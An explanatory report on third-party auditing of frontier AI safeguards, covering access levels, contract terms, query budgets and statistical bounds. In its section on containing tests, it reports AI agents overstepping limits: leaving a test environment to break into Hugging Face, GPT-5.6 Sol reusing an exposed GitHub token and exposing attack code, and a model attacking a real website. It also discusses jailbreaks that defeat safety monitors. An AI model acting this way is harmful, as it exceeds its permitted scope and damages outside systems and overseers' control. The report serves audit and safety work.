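# Third-party auditing of deployed frontier AI systems with limited queries and confidential information

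## What a safety configuration is and how it becomes a set of testable claims

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside organisation checks whether the system matches its developer's claims about it. Finance, aviation and food safety have had outside auditors for decades, but frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems within about a year of the best available, has had little outside auditing so far. Developers sell access to these systems through chat products and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. A model's skill at finding bugs can help a programmer, but it can also help someone break into a network, so developers add safeguards and publish accounts of how well the safeguards work. Customers, insurers and governments mostly have to trust those accounts.

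In these audits, a third-party auditor examines an AI system that the public already uses. The auditor may send only a limited number of queries, called the query budget. Each query is a test input that the audited company (the auditee) has approved. The auditor sees only part of the system and must keep much of what it learns confidential.

The audit examines the safety configuration, which is everything that determines what the deployed system will and will not do. It includes the model version, its safety training, the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before a conversation), the filters and their thresholds, the monitors, the enforcement of rules against accounts, and the access tiers. The model's name identifies very little of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a company can leave a model untouched and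 still change the system's behaviour materially by relaxing one filter threshold, swapping a classifier, or changing the routing for some users at some times of day. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for software developers describes monitors that reroute high-risk cyber traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model.

### One request through the safeguards of GPT-5.5

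OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) publicly describes one such configuration fairly fully. A system card is a developer's description of a model's properties and risks at release. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity on its own risk scale, one step below Critical, and built a safeguard stack for that level of risk. The stack is a series of layers that a request passes through.

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks GPT-5.5 to search a widely used piece of server software for unknown flaws and chain them into a working attack. As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. This request is less clear, because security teams do the same to their own software. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the training, may also get the model to start answering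 even a plainly malicious request.

A topical classifier, which is a small, fast model, then separates text about cybersecurity from everything else. A conversation about recipes gets no review from the next stage, but the request for an attack goes on to a reasoning monitor. This slower language model places the answer in a written taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. OpenAI published the main categories in February 2026, in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex: low-risk dual-use help, high-risk dual-use help (such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning), and harmful actions against other people's systems. For GPT-5.5, the company also uses the monitor to withhold large-scale automated vulnerability research and exploit chaining from the general public. The monitor would therefore most likely block the answer to this request, even if the model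 was willing to help.

The earlier card includes measurements of both components. OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold so that it catches at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that a previous version had missed, all labeled by human experts. The monitor's recall was 88.8%, meaning it flagged 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged. Its precision was 24.1%, so roughly three in four of the answers it flagged did not belong in the forbidden categories. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to miss fewer forbidden answers.

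Account-level enforcement works over a longer period. If a user keeps sending prohibited requests, the account may cross a risk threshold, and OpenAI may then review it automatically or manually, restrict it, or ban it. This enforcement would also apply to an auditor who sends hundreds of prohibited requests from one account, so the auditor and OpenAI have to agree beforehand whether to leave it on.

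The last layer is identity-gated access. Through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI gives verified defenders more permissive use of the model. A security engineer who has passed the identity checks could send the same request, word for word, and get help without violating the policy. Whether an answer violates the policy therefore depends partly on who asked, so the results of a safeguard test mean little unless the test specifies what kind of account sends the queries.

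OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external testing campaigns. However, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify that the configuration was effective.

### Audits, capability evaluations and red-teaming

Most outside work on GPT-5.5 before its release consisted of capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model's knowledge of biology with the biological content filters off. This made sense for measuring knowledge, since a filter that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could have answered correctly. An auditor of safeguards instead needs every filter on and configured as it is for the public.

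Red-teaming is a search for failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes it from expert probing of capability because red-teamers set out to stress-test particular safeguards. Before the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, OpenAI ran two campaigns against the reasoning monitor on earlier models, which took 3,526 hours in total. In one, testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that unlock a whole set of prohibited requests. Of their 21 submissions, 6 worked on all six test prompts and another 14 worked on at least four. In the other, testers submitted 279 reports of suspected gaps, and 132 proved to be cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have.

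The testers searched for failures and reported the ones they thought they had found, so 132 out of 279 is not a miss rate. Nobody knows how many violating answers the monitor caught. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard can fail and roughly how much labour it takes to find a failure, so it can refute a claim that the safeguard never fails. To check a claim that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, an auditor needs a defined set of cases and a count of both failures and successes.

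Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or a company. They use "assessment" for either. They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party that provides assurance to others. Frontier AI auditing combines rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Evaluation matters because a company can protect itself by claiming very little. If its only claim is that it thought about safety before launch, verification adds almost nothing, and the auditor has to apply a standard from the company's own policies, from law or from industry practice.

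### What the auditor can see, and why access is scarce

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe the usual scale of access, which comes from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees only outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (its learned numbers) and internal computations, and can train the model further. Grey-box access covers everything in between. Its most useful forms for an audit of safeguards let the auditor see each filter's decisions, see the monitor's reasoning, and turn off individual safeguard layers. Auditors sometimes also receive a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals reduced or removed, which shows what the remaining layers would have to stop if the refusal training failed. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box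 access, for documents, source code and the company's internal test results.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box access is worth in an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for treating it as the indispensable minimum, on the grounds that queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and that their results are faithful to how that system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues had argued earlier the same year that the space of possible inputs is far too large for queries to give a general understanding, and that an outsider with black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Both positions hold, for different claims. Outputs are the best evidence of what finally reaches the user but poor evidence about any one layer, because a refusal looks much the same whether the model declined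 or a monitor stepped in. The auditor also reaches the system through an audit endpoint, a connection that may differ from the public one, so the results describe public behaviour only if the same configuration runs behind both.

Auditees ration queries even though an API can answer thousands an hour. One reason is cost, much of which is expert time. In the GPT-5.3-Codex campaign on missed blocks, a report counted as a true finding only when two expert labellers agreed. At that standard, 1,000 queries could mean 2,000 expert judgements. Release schedules are another reason. Companies also fear copying, since a rival could train on a large collection of a model's answers, and a large collection of filter decisions would show roughly what the filter blocks. Finally, each successful test of a prohibited request produces some of the hazardous material that the safeguards are meant to block, and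 somebody has to store it.

Information is scarce for related reasons. Model weights, training data and internal tools are trade secrets. Attackers could use the details of a safeguard to defeat it, and OpenAI left such details of its cyber safeguards out of the public summary of its internal report. Logs of real conversations would be excellent evidence of how a filter performs, but they contain users' private information, and privacy law limits who may read them. Brundage and colleagues also mention export controls, which can bar foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

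### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much a sceptical outsider can rely on an audit's conclusion, given the auditor's access and methods. An audit with three weeks of API access and one with two years of access to everything may both end in a favourable opinion, and readers need a way to tell these opinions apart.

| Level | Time and typical access | Example of a conclusion | What may escape the auditor |
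|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several model versions, switches for safety classifiers, some non-public documents | A three-week test through the API found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
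| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation (signed reports from processors on the program they run), inspections at short notice | The company complies with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

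The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. AAL-3 catches most concealment, and only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception by a determined and well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate that an engagement costs $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, and that higher levels cost several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

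The scheme is a proposal, and several of its many authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. It is useful in practice because it requires auditors to declare what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues also warn that any audit of a single system can make an "abstraction error", a finding that is correct about the part examined but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might clear the flagship product while a riskier internal version runs elsewhere.

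### From a statement to a claim

OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5 as having "our strongest set of safeguards to date". This may well be true, but it is too vague to be of much use to an auditor. A testable claim needs a population of requests, a measure with a threshold, a set of conditions (including which safeguard layers are running) and a date.

A model's measured violation rate can depend heavily on the population of conversations tested. On a benchmark of difficult conversations, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.822 for harassment, meaning that about 17.8% of its responses broke the policy. On a sample that resembles ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential violations of the same policy. The scoring differs in detail, but the model is the same and the first rate is more than 300 times the second. If a claim doesn't specify the population,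 a company could honestly quote either rate.

The next part of a testable claim is its conditions, which OpenAI states well for its 0.056% figure. The company specifies that the figure covers the model alone, without the other layers of the stack, that it is based on anonymised conversations from an earlier model's traffic, and that the method is experimental and sometimes significantly biased. But the figure is an estimate with no threshold, so no audit result could show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

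The number of attempts is an easily forgotten condition. After about ten hours of work on GPT-5.3-Codex, UK AISI had a jailbreak that OpenAI reports as scoring 0.778 at "pass@200", meaning that at least one of 200 tries succeeded for about 78% of the test requests. If a stack lets through 1% of prohibited requests on any single try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A claim of "under 1%" could therefore be accurate for single requests but offer little assurance against an attacker who keeps trying, unless account enforcement cuts the attacker off well before the 200th try.

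Each claim needs a date because the configuration can change. OpenAI updated the monitor's configuration a few times during the red-teaming of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, and the published results use an earlier version of the policy that defines a violation. Such results may not reflect the current monitor or policy. The claim should therefore name the versions of the configuration and the policy as well as the date.

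Some well-formed claims cannot be tested with queries alone. For example, an auditor could draw four claims from the GPT-5.5 card that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that the stack blocks a given class of requests from ordinary accounts, which the auditor can test from outside by sending such requests and counting how many are blocked. The second is that OpenAI restricts accounts that cross a risk threshold. The auditor can test this in part by misusing an account and waiting to see whether it is restricted, but only logs and interviews will show whether a person reviewed the case. The third is that the trusted-access programme verifies its members' identities, which the auditor can check through documents and a walkthrough of the procedure. The fourth is that an internal advisory group found the safeguards sufficient, as OpenAI reports. Queries cannot test this claim, so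 the auditor needs minutes, the report that the group read, and conversations with the people who attended. If the company will not provide such evidence, it may instead offer a written assurance, which is a formal statement that the claim is true. Brundage and colleagues include signed statements of this sort among the ordinary sources of an audit and note that the auditor relies on them heavily at AAL-1.

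### An invented audit with 1,000 queries

The later steps use an example in which the company, the auditor and all figures are invented. The company runs a public AI system with a stack much like that of GPT-5.5, and the auditor can use up to 1,000 approved queries to examine it. The company makes three claims.

Claim A is that under 1% of prohibited cyber requests, from a class the two parties have defined in writing, get through the whole stack. A request "gets through" if a violating answer reaches the user on a single attempt from an ordinary, unverified account, with every layer running as configured on a named date.

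Claim B is that the output monitor catches at least 90% of violating answers, so the population is only the answers that break the policy. OpenAI's published figure of 88.8% would fall just short of this threshold, but it was measured on a test set chosen for its difficulty, so the invented company has to specify how hard its cases are. It also has to specify what counts as the monitor. If a topical classifier runs first, any answer it fails to pass on never reaches the reasoning monitor, so the two together have lower recall than the reasoning monitor alone.

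Claim C is that the audit endpoint runs the public configuration. It includes no percentage and is either true or false on a given day.

The company could pass Claim A while failing Claim B, so a good result for the whole stack is no evidence that the monitor works. Let *c* be the share of prohibited requests to which the model writes a violating answer, and *r* the share of those answers that the monitor catches. If no other layer intervenes, the share that gets through is *c*(1 − *r*). When *r* is 90%, Claim A holds only if the model complies with fewer than 10% of the requests. But if the model complies with 0.5% of them, Claim A holds even if the monitor catches nothing.

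Claim B is harder to test within the query budget than Claim A, because only violating answers count towards it. All 1,000 queries can count towards Claim A, but if the model complies with 5% of requests, they will produce only about 50 violating answers. With black-box access alone, the auditor also cannot see which of those 50 the monitor stopped. It needs grey-box access for that, and probably a helpful-only model to supply more violating answers.

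Claims A and B both depend on Claim C. If the company has set a stricter threshold on the audit endpoint than on the public one, the auditor may test Claims A and B carefully but learn only about a system that no member of the public uses. Brundage and colleagues place the check that the audited model is the deployed one at AAL-2, above what they regard as the peak of current practice.

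## Agreeing access, confidentiality and the right to publish

The company and the auditor sign a contract before the first query, and its terms limit what the auditor can later conclude. In the invented audit, a company with the right to reject any query or veto the final report could get a favourable opinion on all three claims without changing any filter.

Few of these contracts are public. Some of the most detailed public terms come from four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside the company for weeks or months. The four agreements cover internal models and training rather than the safeguards on a public product, but an audit of a deployed system needs clauses on the same subjects. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce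 does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) also cover the other two organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against the company's controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
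| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still lacked an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no fee; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internal computations | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

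### How deep the access goes

People in the field use "access" to mean several things at once. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them: access to the model, information about it, and time. The time evaluators get can range from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper uses these three aspects to define three access levels and matches each level to a phrase in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means.

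| Level | Model access and information | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" processes |

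The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they accept that the standards may change. Their levels (ALs) describe what the auditor received. The similarly abbreviated AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion. An auditor with white-box access for three days could still offer only limited assurance.

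A contract for an audit of safeguards is safer if it lists each item of access by name instead of promising "grey-box access". Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests of dangerous capabilities, so by grey-box access they mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. They count helpful-only models and disabled classifiers as things an evaluator can use with black-box access. The invented auditor, who has to test Claim B, needs the output monitor's decisions and has little use for next-word probabilities. If the contract promised only "grey-box access", the company could meet it by providing the probabilities and still withhold the decisions.

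The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, mostly leaves it to the developer to decide how much access an auditor gets. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members' practices, in which outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. Developers bring them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That principle gives an auditor little basis for arguing that the access is too shallow, since the developer also judges which signals would be meaningful.

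*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. It lists seven security risks, including model theft, accidental exposure and compromised credentials, and rates them against six types of access. It also proposes countermeasures and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project and frontier labs took part in the workshops, so the paper is hardly hostile to developers. If a company refuses to show filter decisions "for security reasons", an auditor can ask which of the seven risks it has in mind and which countermeasure would reduce that risk enough.

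Agreements should avoid clauses that grant "appropriate" or "agreed" access and leave the company to interpret it later. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's terms with METR for referring to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" without defining them. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Transluce has a more useful clause, under which it can request more access as the work proceeds and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions.

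### Approving, sending and logging the queries

A company has reasonable grounds to review queries before the auditor sends them, because some might produce hazardous material or fall outside the claims being audited. But approving each query individually also lets the company choose what it is tested on.

Suppose the invented auditor drafts 1,000 prohibited cyber requests, of which 20 would get through the stack. The true rate is 2%, so Claim A, which promises a rate under 1%, is false. The company reviews the requests, recognises 15 of the 20 as likely to succeed, and rejects them for plausible reasons. The auditor sends the other 985, sees 5 get through, and accurately reports a rate of about 0.5% for the requests it sent, which wrongly suggests that Claim A is true.

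The parties can avoid most of this if the company approves classes of request from a written description and may reject an individual query only on grounds listed in the contract. The auditor should also count the rejections. If it treats the 15 rejected requests as unknown, between 5 and 20 of the original 1,000 would get through (0.5% to 2%), so the auditor can't confirm Claim A.

Slow approval can do as much damage as selective approval. If the company takes two working days to approve each batch of 20 queries, and the auditor has to wait for each batch, 1,000 queries take 100 working days. By then the company may well have changed the configuration specified in Claim A. The contract therefore needs a deadline, after which a batch counts as approved if the company has not replied.

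Rate limits raise a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues note that a commercial service's rate limits may stop an outsider from collecting enough results for statistical significance. The auditor wants a higher limit so that it can finish before the configuration changes, and the company wants to protect its servers and detect misuse. They can usually agree on a number, but the auditor should check that the account with the higher limit still passes through the same filters as an ordinary one.

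The company needs a log of who connected and what they did, and the auditor needs its own complete record of inputs, outputs, errors and times. An auditor that agrees to work from a summary of the company's log gives up its main evidence. The company's log also shows its engineers where the safeguards are failing during the test, so they may change the safeguards before it ends. OpenAI updated its cyber monitor during its own red-teaming campaign, which is sensible engineering, but in an audit it would mix results from different versions of the system. The contract can freeze the configuration for the length of the test, or require the company to report the time and content of every change so that the auditor can analyse the results from before and after it separately.

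### Keeping the test items from the company

The usual non-disclosure agreement (NDA) binds the auditor. The auditor needs a promise in return, because its test items lose their value once the company can prepare for them. An engineer could add the auditor's requests to the training examples for a filter, which would then block them and close paraphrases of them. The measured failure rate would fall towards zero, while the rate for requests the auditor never sent might barely change. This could happen unintentionally, because a company that collects requests its filters miss in order to improve them would collect the auditor's too.

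Approval by class helps here too. The company sees the description and a few sample items, which the auditor then discards, and the real items stay with the auditor until it sends them. After that the company has them in its logs whatever the contract says. The auditor can still ask the company to promise four things:

- not to train any model or filter on the items, or add them to a blocklist;
- to let only named security staff read them, and nobody who works on the safeguards under test;
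- to keep them out of the datasets that its teams draw on later;
- to delete them by an agreed date.

The auditor can't easily check whether the company keeps these promises. It can limit the damage by holding some items back until the last day, so that one leak doesn't spoil them all.

The auditor eventually has to disclose the failures so that the company can repair them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is fair for a working jailbreak, which others could copy from the report. But the repair also changes the system, so the opinion should give the result before the repair and, if the auditor has fresh test items left, the result after it. The delay also needs an end date, because a clause that allows publication "once remediation is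 complete" lets a company postpone a bad report by leaving the repair unfinished.

### People, data and money

OpenAI must approve each Transluce researcher before the pilot, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable request from a company about to show outsiders its unreleased models. But an unlimited veto would also let the company exclude the one person who knows how its filters fail. The auditor should therefore insist on written reasons for each rejection, chosen from a fixed list, and state in its report how many people the company rejected.

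When an audit ends, the company wants its confidential information back, but the auditor wants to keep enough evidence to defend its opinion if the company later disputes it. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, document rooms on the company's premises and escorts for visitors. These protect confidential information during the audit but don't settle who keeps the evidence afterwards. If the auditor must destroy everything on completion, including its own notes, it has no evidence to answer a challenge. One compromise is for a third party to hold a sealed copy that neither side can open alone.

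Auditors in any industry have a conflict of interest when the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic engagement costs several hundred thousand dollars. If the company pays, the contract should fix the fee in advance and make it due whatever the auditor finds, with no right to cancel once bad results appear. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace. This removes the simplest conflict of interest, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, and an evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

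Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company at least recognises the problem.

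### Redaction, employee statements and refusals

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a note on its independence, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Readers at least know that approval was required, but they can't tell what the post would have contained otherwise.

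Companies can also accept a narrower right of approval that covers only the disclosure of their non-public information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared internal models and non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This arrangement gives an auditor more room to publish an unwelcome conclusion than if the company had to approve the whole text.

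Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi quotes, restrict OpenAI further. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because the information could be unfavourable.

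That promise restricts OpenAI's motives, which an outsider can seldom prove. Many embarrassing facts about a safeguard are also useful to an attacker, so the company can often cite a security reason. Apollo Research's right to explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions is probably the stronger protection, because Apollo can use it without proving intent. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". The most damaging clause an auditor could sign would forbid it to reveal the terms themselves, since readers would then mistake a heavily restricted audit for an unrestricted one. Transluce plans to document how its conditions compare with AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum.

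Apollo Research also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so. The rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or may be guessing about another team's work. But suppose an engineer at the invented company mentions that nobody reviews flagged accounts at weekends. To publish this, the auditor would need either logs that show the gap or written confirmation from the company, which it would be reluctant to give.

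Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results on internal-only models. That restriction would be particularly harmful in an audit of safeguards, because helpful-only models are internal by nature. Under the same clause, the invented auditor could test Claim B with a helpful-only model but would have to leave the result out of its report. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee oversees OpenAI independently of its management, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed.

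### The dispute over "employee-like" access

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the complaint that the November agreements fall well short of his promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

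OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek a company statement about things they learn informally. OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, says the company is opening the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. Charnock and colleagues favour more access, but they grant that supervising outsiders takes up staff time and that outsiders could leak secrets, though they think leaks are unlikely.

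The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots could still be useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model, shortly before release, miss risks that arise while the company uses the model internally, as well as weaknesses in the procedures around it, such as monitors that don't cover every deployment. Four months inside is a long time by recent standards. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

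Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap that matters more for auditing than the missing Slack messages. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building such work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims, and warns that it may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

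The argument intensified because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three say that the new arrangements retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have an obvious grievance, and Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. Justified or not, the dismissals could discourage other employees from mentioning problems to auditors, because employees can't be sure what they are allowed to share. An audit contract can help by giving named staff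 written permission to answer questions within the audit's scope and promising that the company won't punish them for truthful answers.

### Which audits a company can refuse

OpenAI signed the November agreements voluntarily. It says they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls, but that accord is also voluntary. A company that volunteers for an audit can bargain over every clause, and if the auditor rejects the terms, the public gets no audit.

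The European Union has the clearest powers to compel access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or to the source code, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission decides when to use these powers, and they give private auditors no right of access of their own.

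The Code of Practice comes closer to the ordinary auditor's situation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories accept requirements on access, information and time for outside evaluators. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, "appropriate" in the Code may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. If their mapping is right, a signatory that offers only AL1 can argue that it has complied.

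California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they approach third-party assessment, but doesn't require them to commission any. The state also sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to produce documents, but an auditor working under a voluntary contract cannot.

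### Containing a test with the safeguards off

An auditor who asks for a helpful-only model, or for filters to be turned off, becomes responsible for containing the test. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden flag. AISI disabled the cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying capability and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The task prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't specify what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

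UK AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models, according to OpenAI (2026). In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that another company's agent had left exposed. It also registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet, with attack code on it. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

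The evaluation began on 25 July. UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection. An auditee would reasonably want to hear sooner, and a contract could require notice within a day.

In a second incident that month, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, so a model attacked a real website and found and used credentials to operate it.

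After the two incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope with testers, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. That is a reasonable list of what a containment clause should cover. The Irregular case suggests another easy precaution, checking every invented name against real domains before the test begins.

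In the invented audit, the helpful-only model for Claim B needs no tools or network connection. It only writes text, so it can't register accounts or attack a website. Its answers may still contain working attack code, so the contract should specify who may read them and forbid anyone from running the code. It should also require the auditor to stop and warn the software's maker if an answer exposes an unknown flaw in a real product.

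## Planning a fixed number of queries

Once both sides have signed the contract, the auditor should write a plan for using its queries before sending the first one. Confirming that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 queries from a budget of 1,000, even if the safeguard never fails during the test. The plan should state how many queries the auditor will use for each claim, how it will choose them, and which results would confirm or refute the claim.

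### What a run of clean answers supports

Suppose the auditor draws *n* requests at random from the class that Claim A covers, sends each one once, and receives no violating answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a system that fails once in 10,000 requests would usually pass this test. The auditor therefore needs to ask how high the failure rate *p* could be before a run with no violations would be surprising.

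Each request has a chance of 1 − *p* of a clean answer. If the requests are independent, the chance that all *n* come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a result counts as surprising if it would happen no more than 5% of the time, so the auditor sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% means that auditors who always use this method will state a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of their audits.

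For large *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean answers | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% |

With 298 clean answers the exact bound is still a hair above 1%, so 299 is the smallest number that supports "under 1%".

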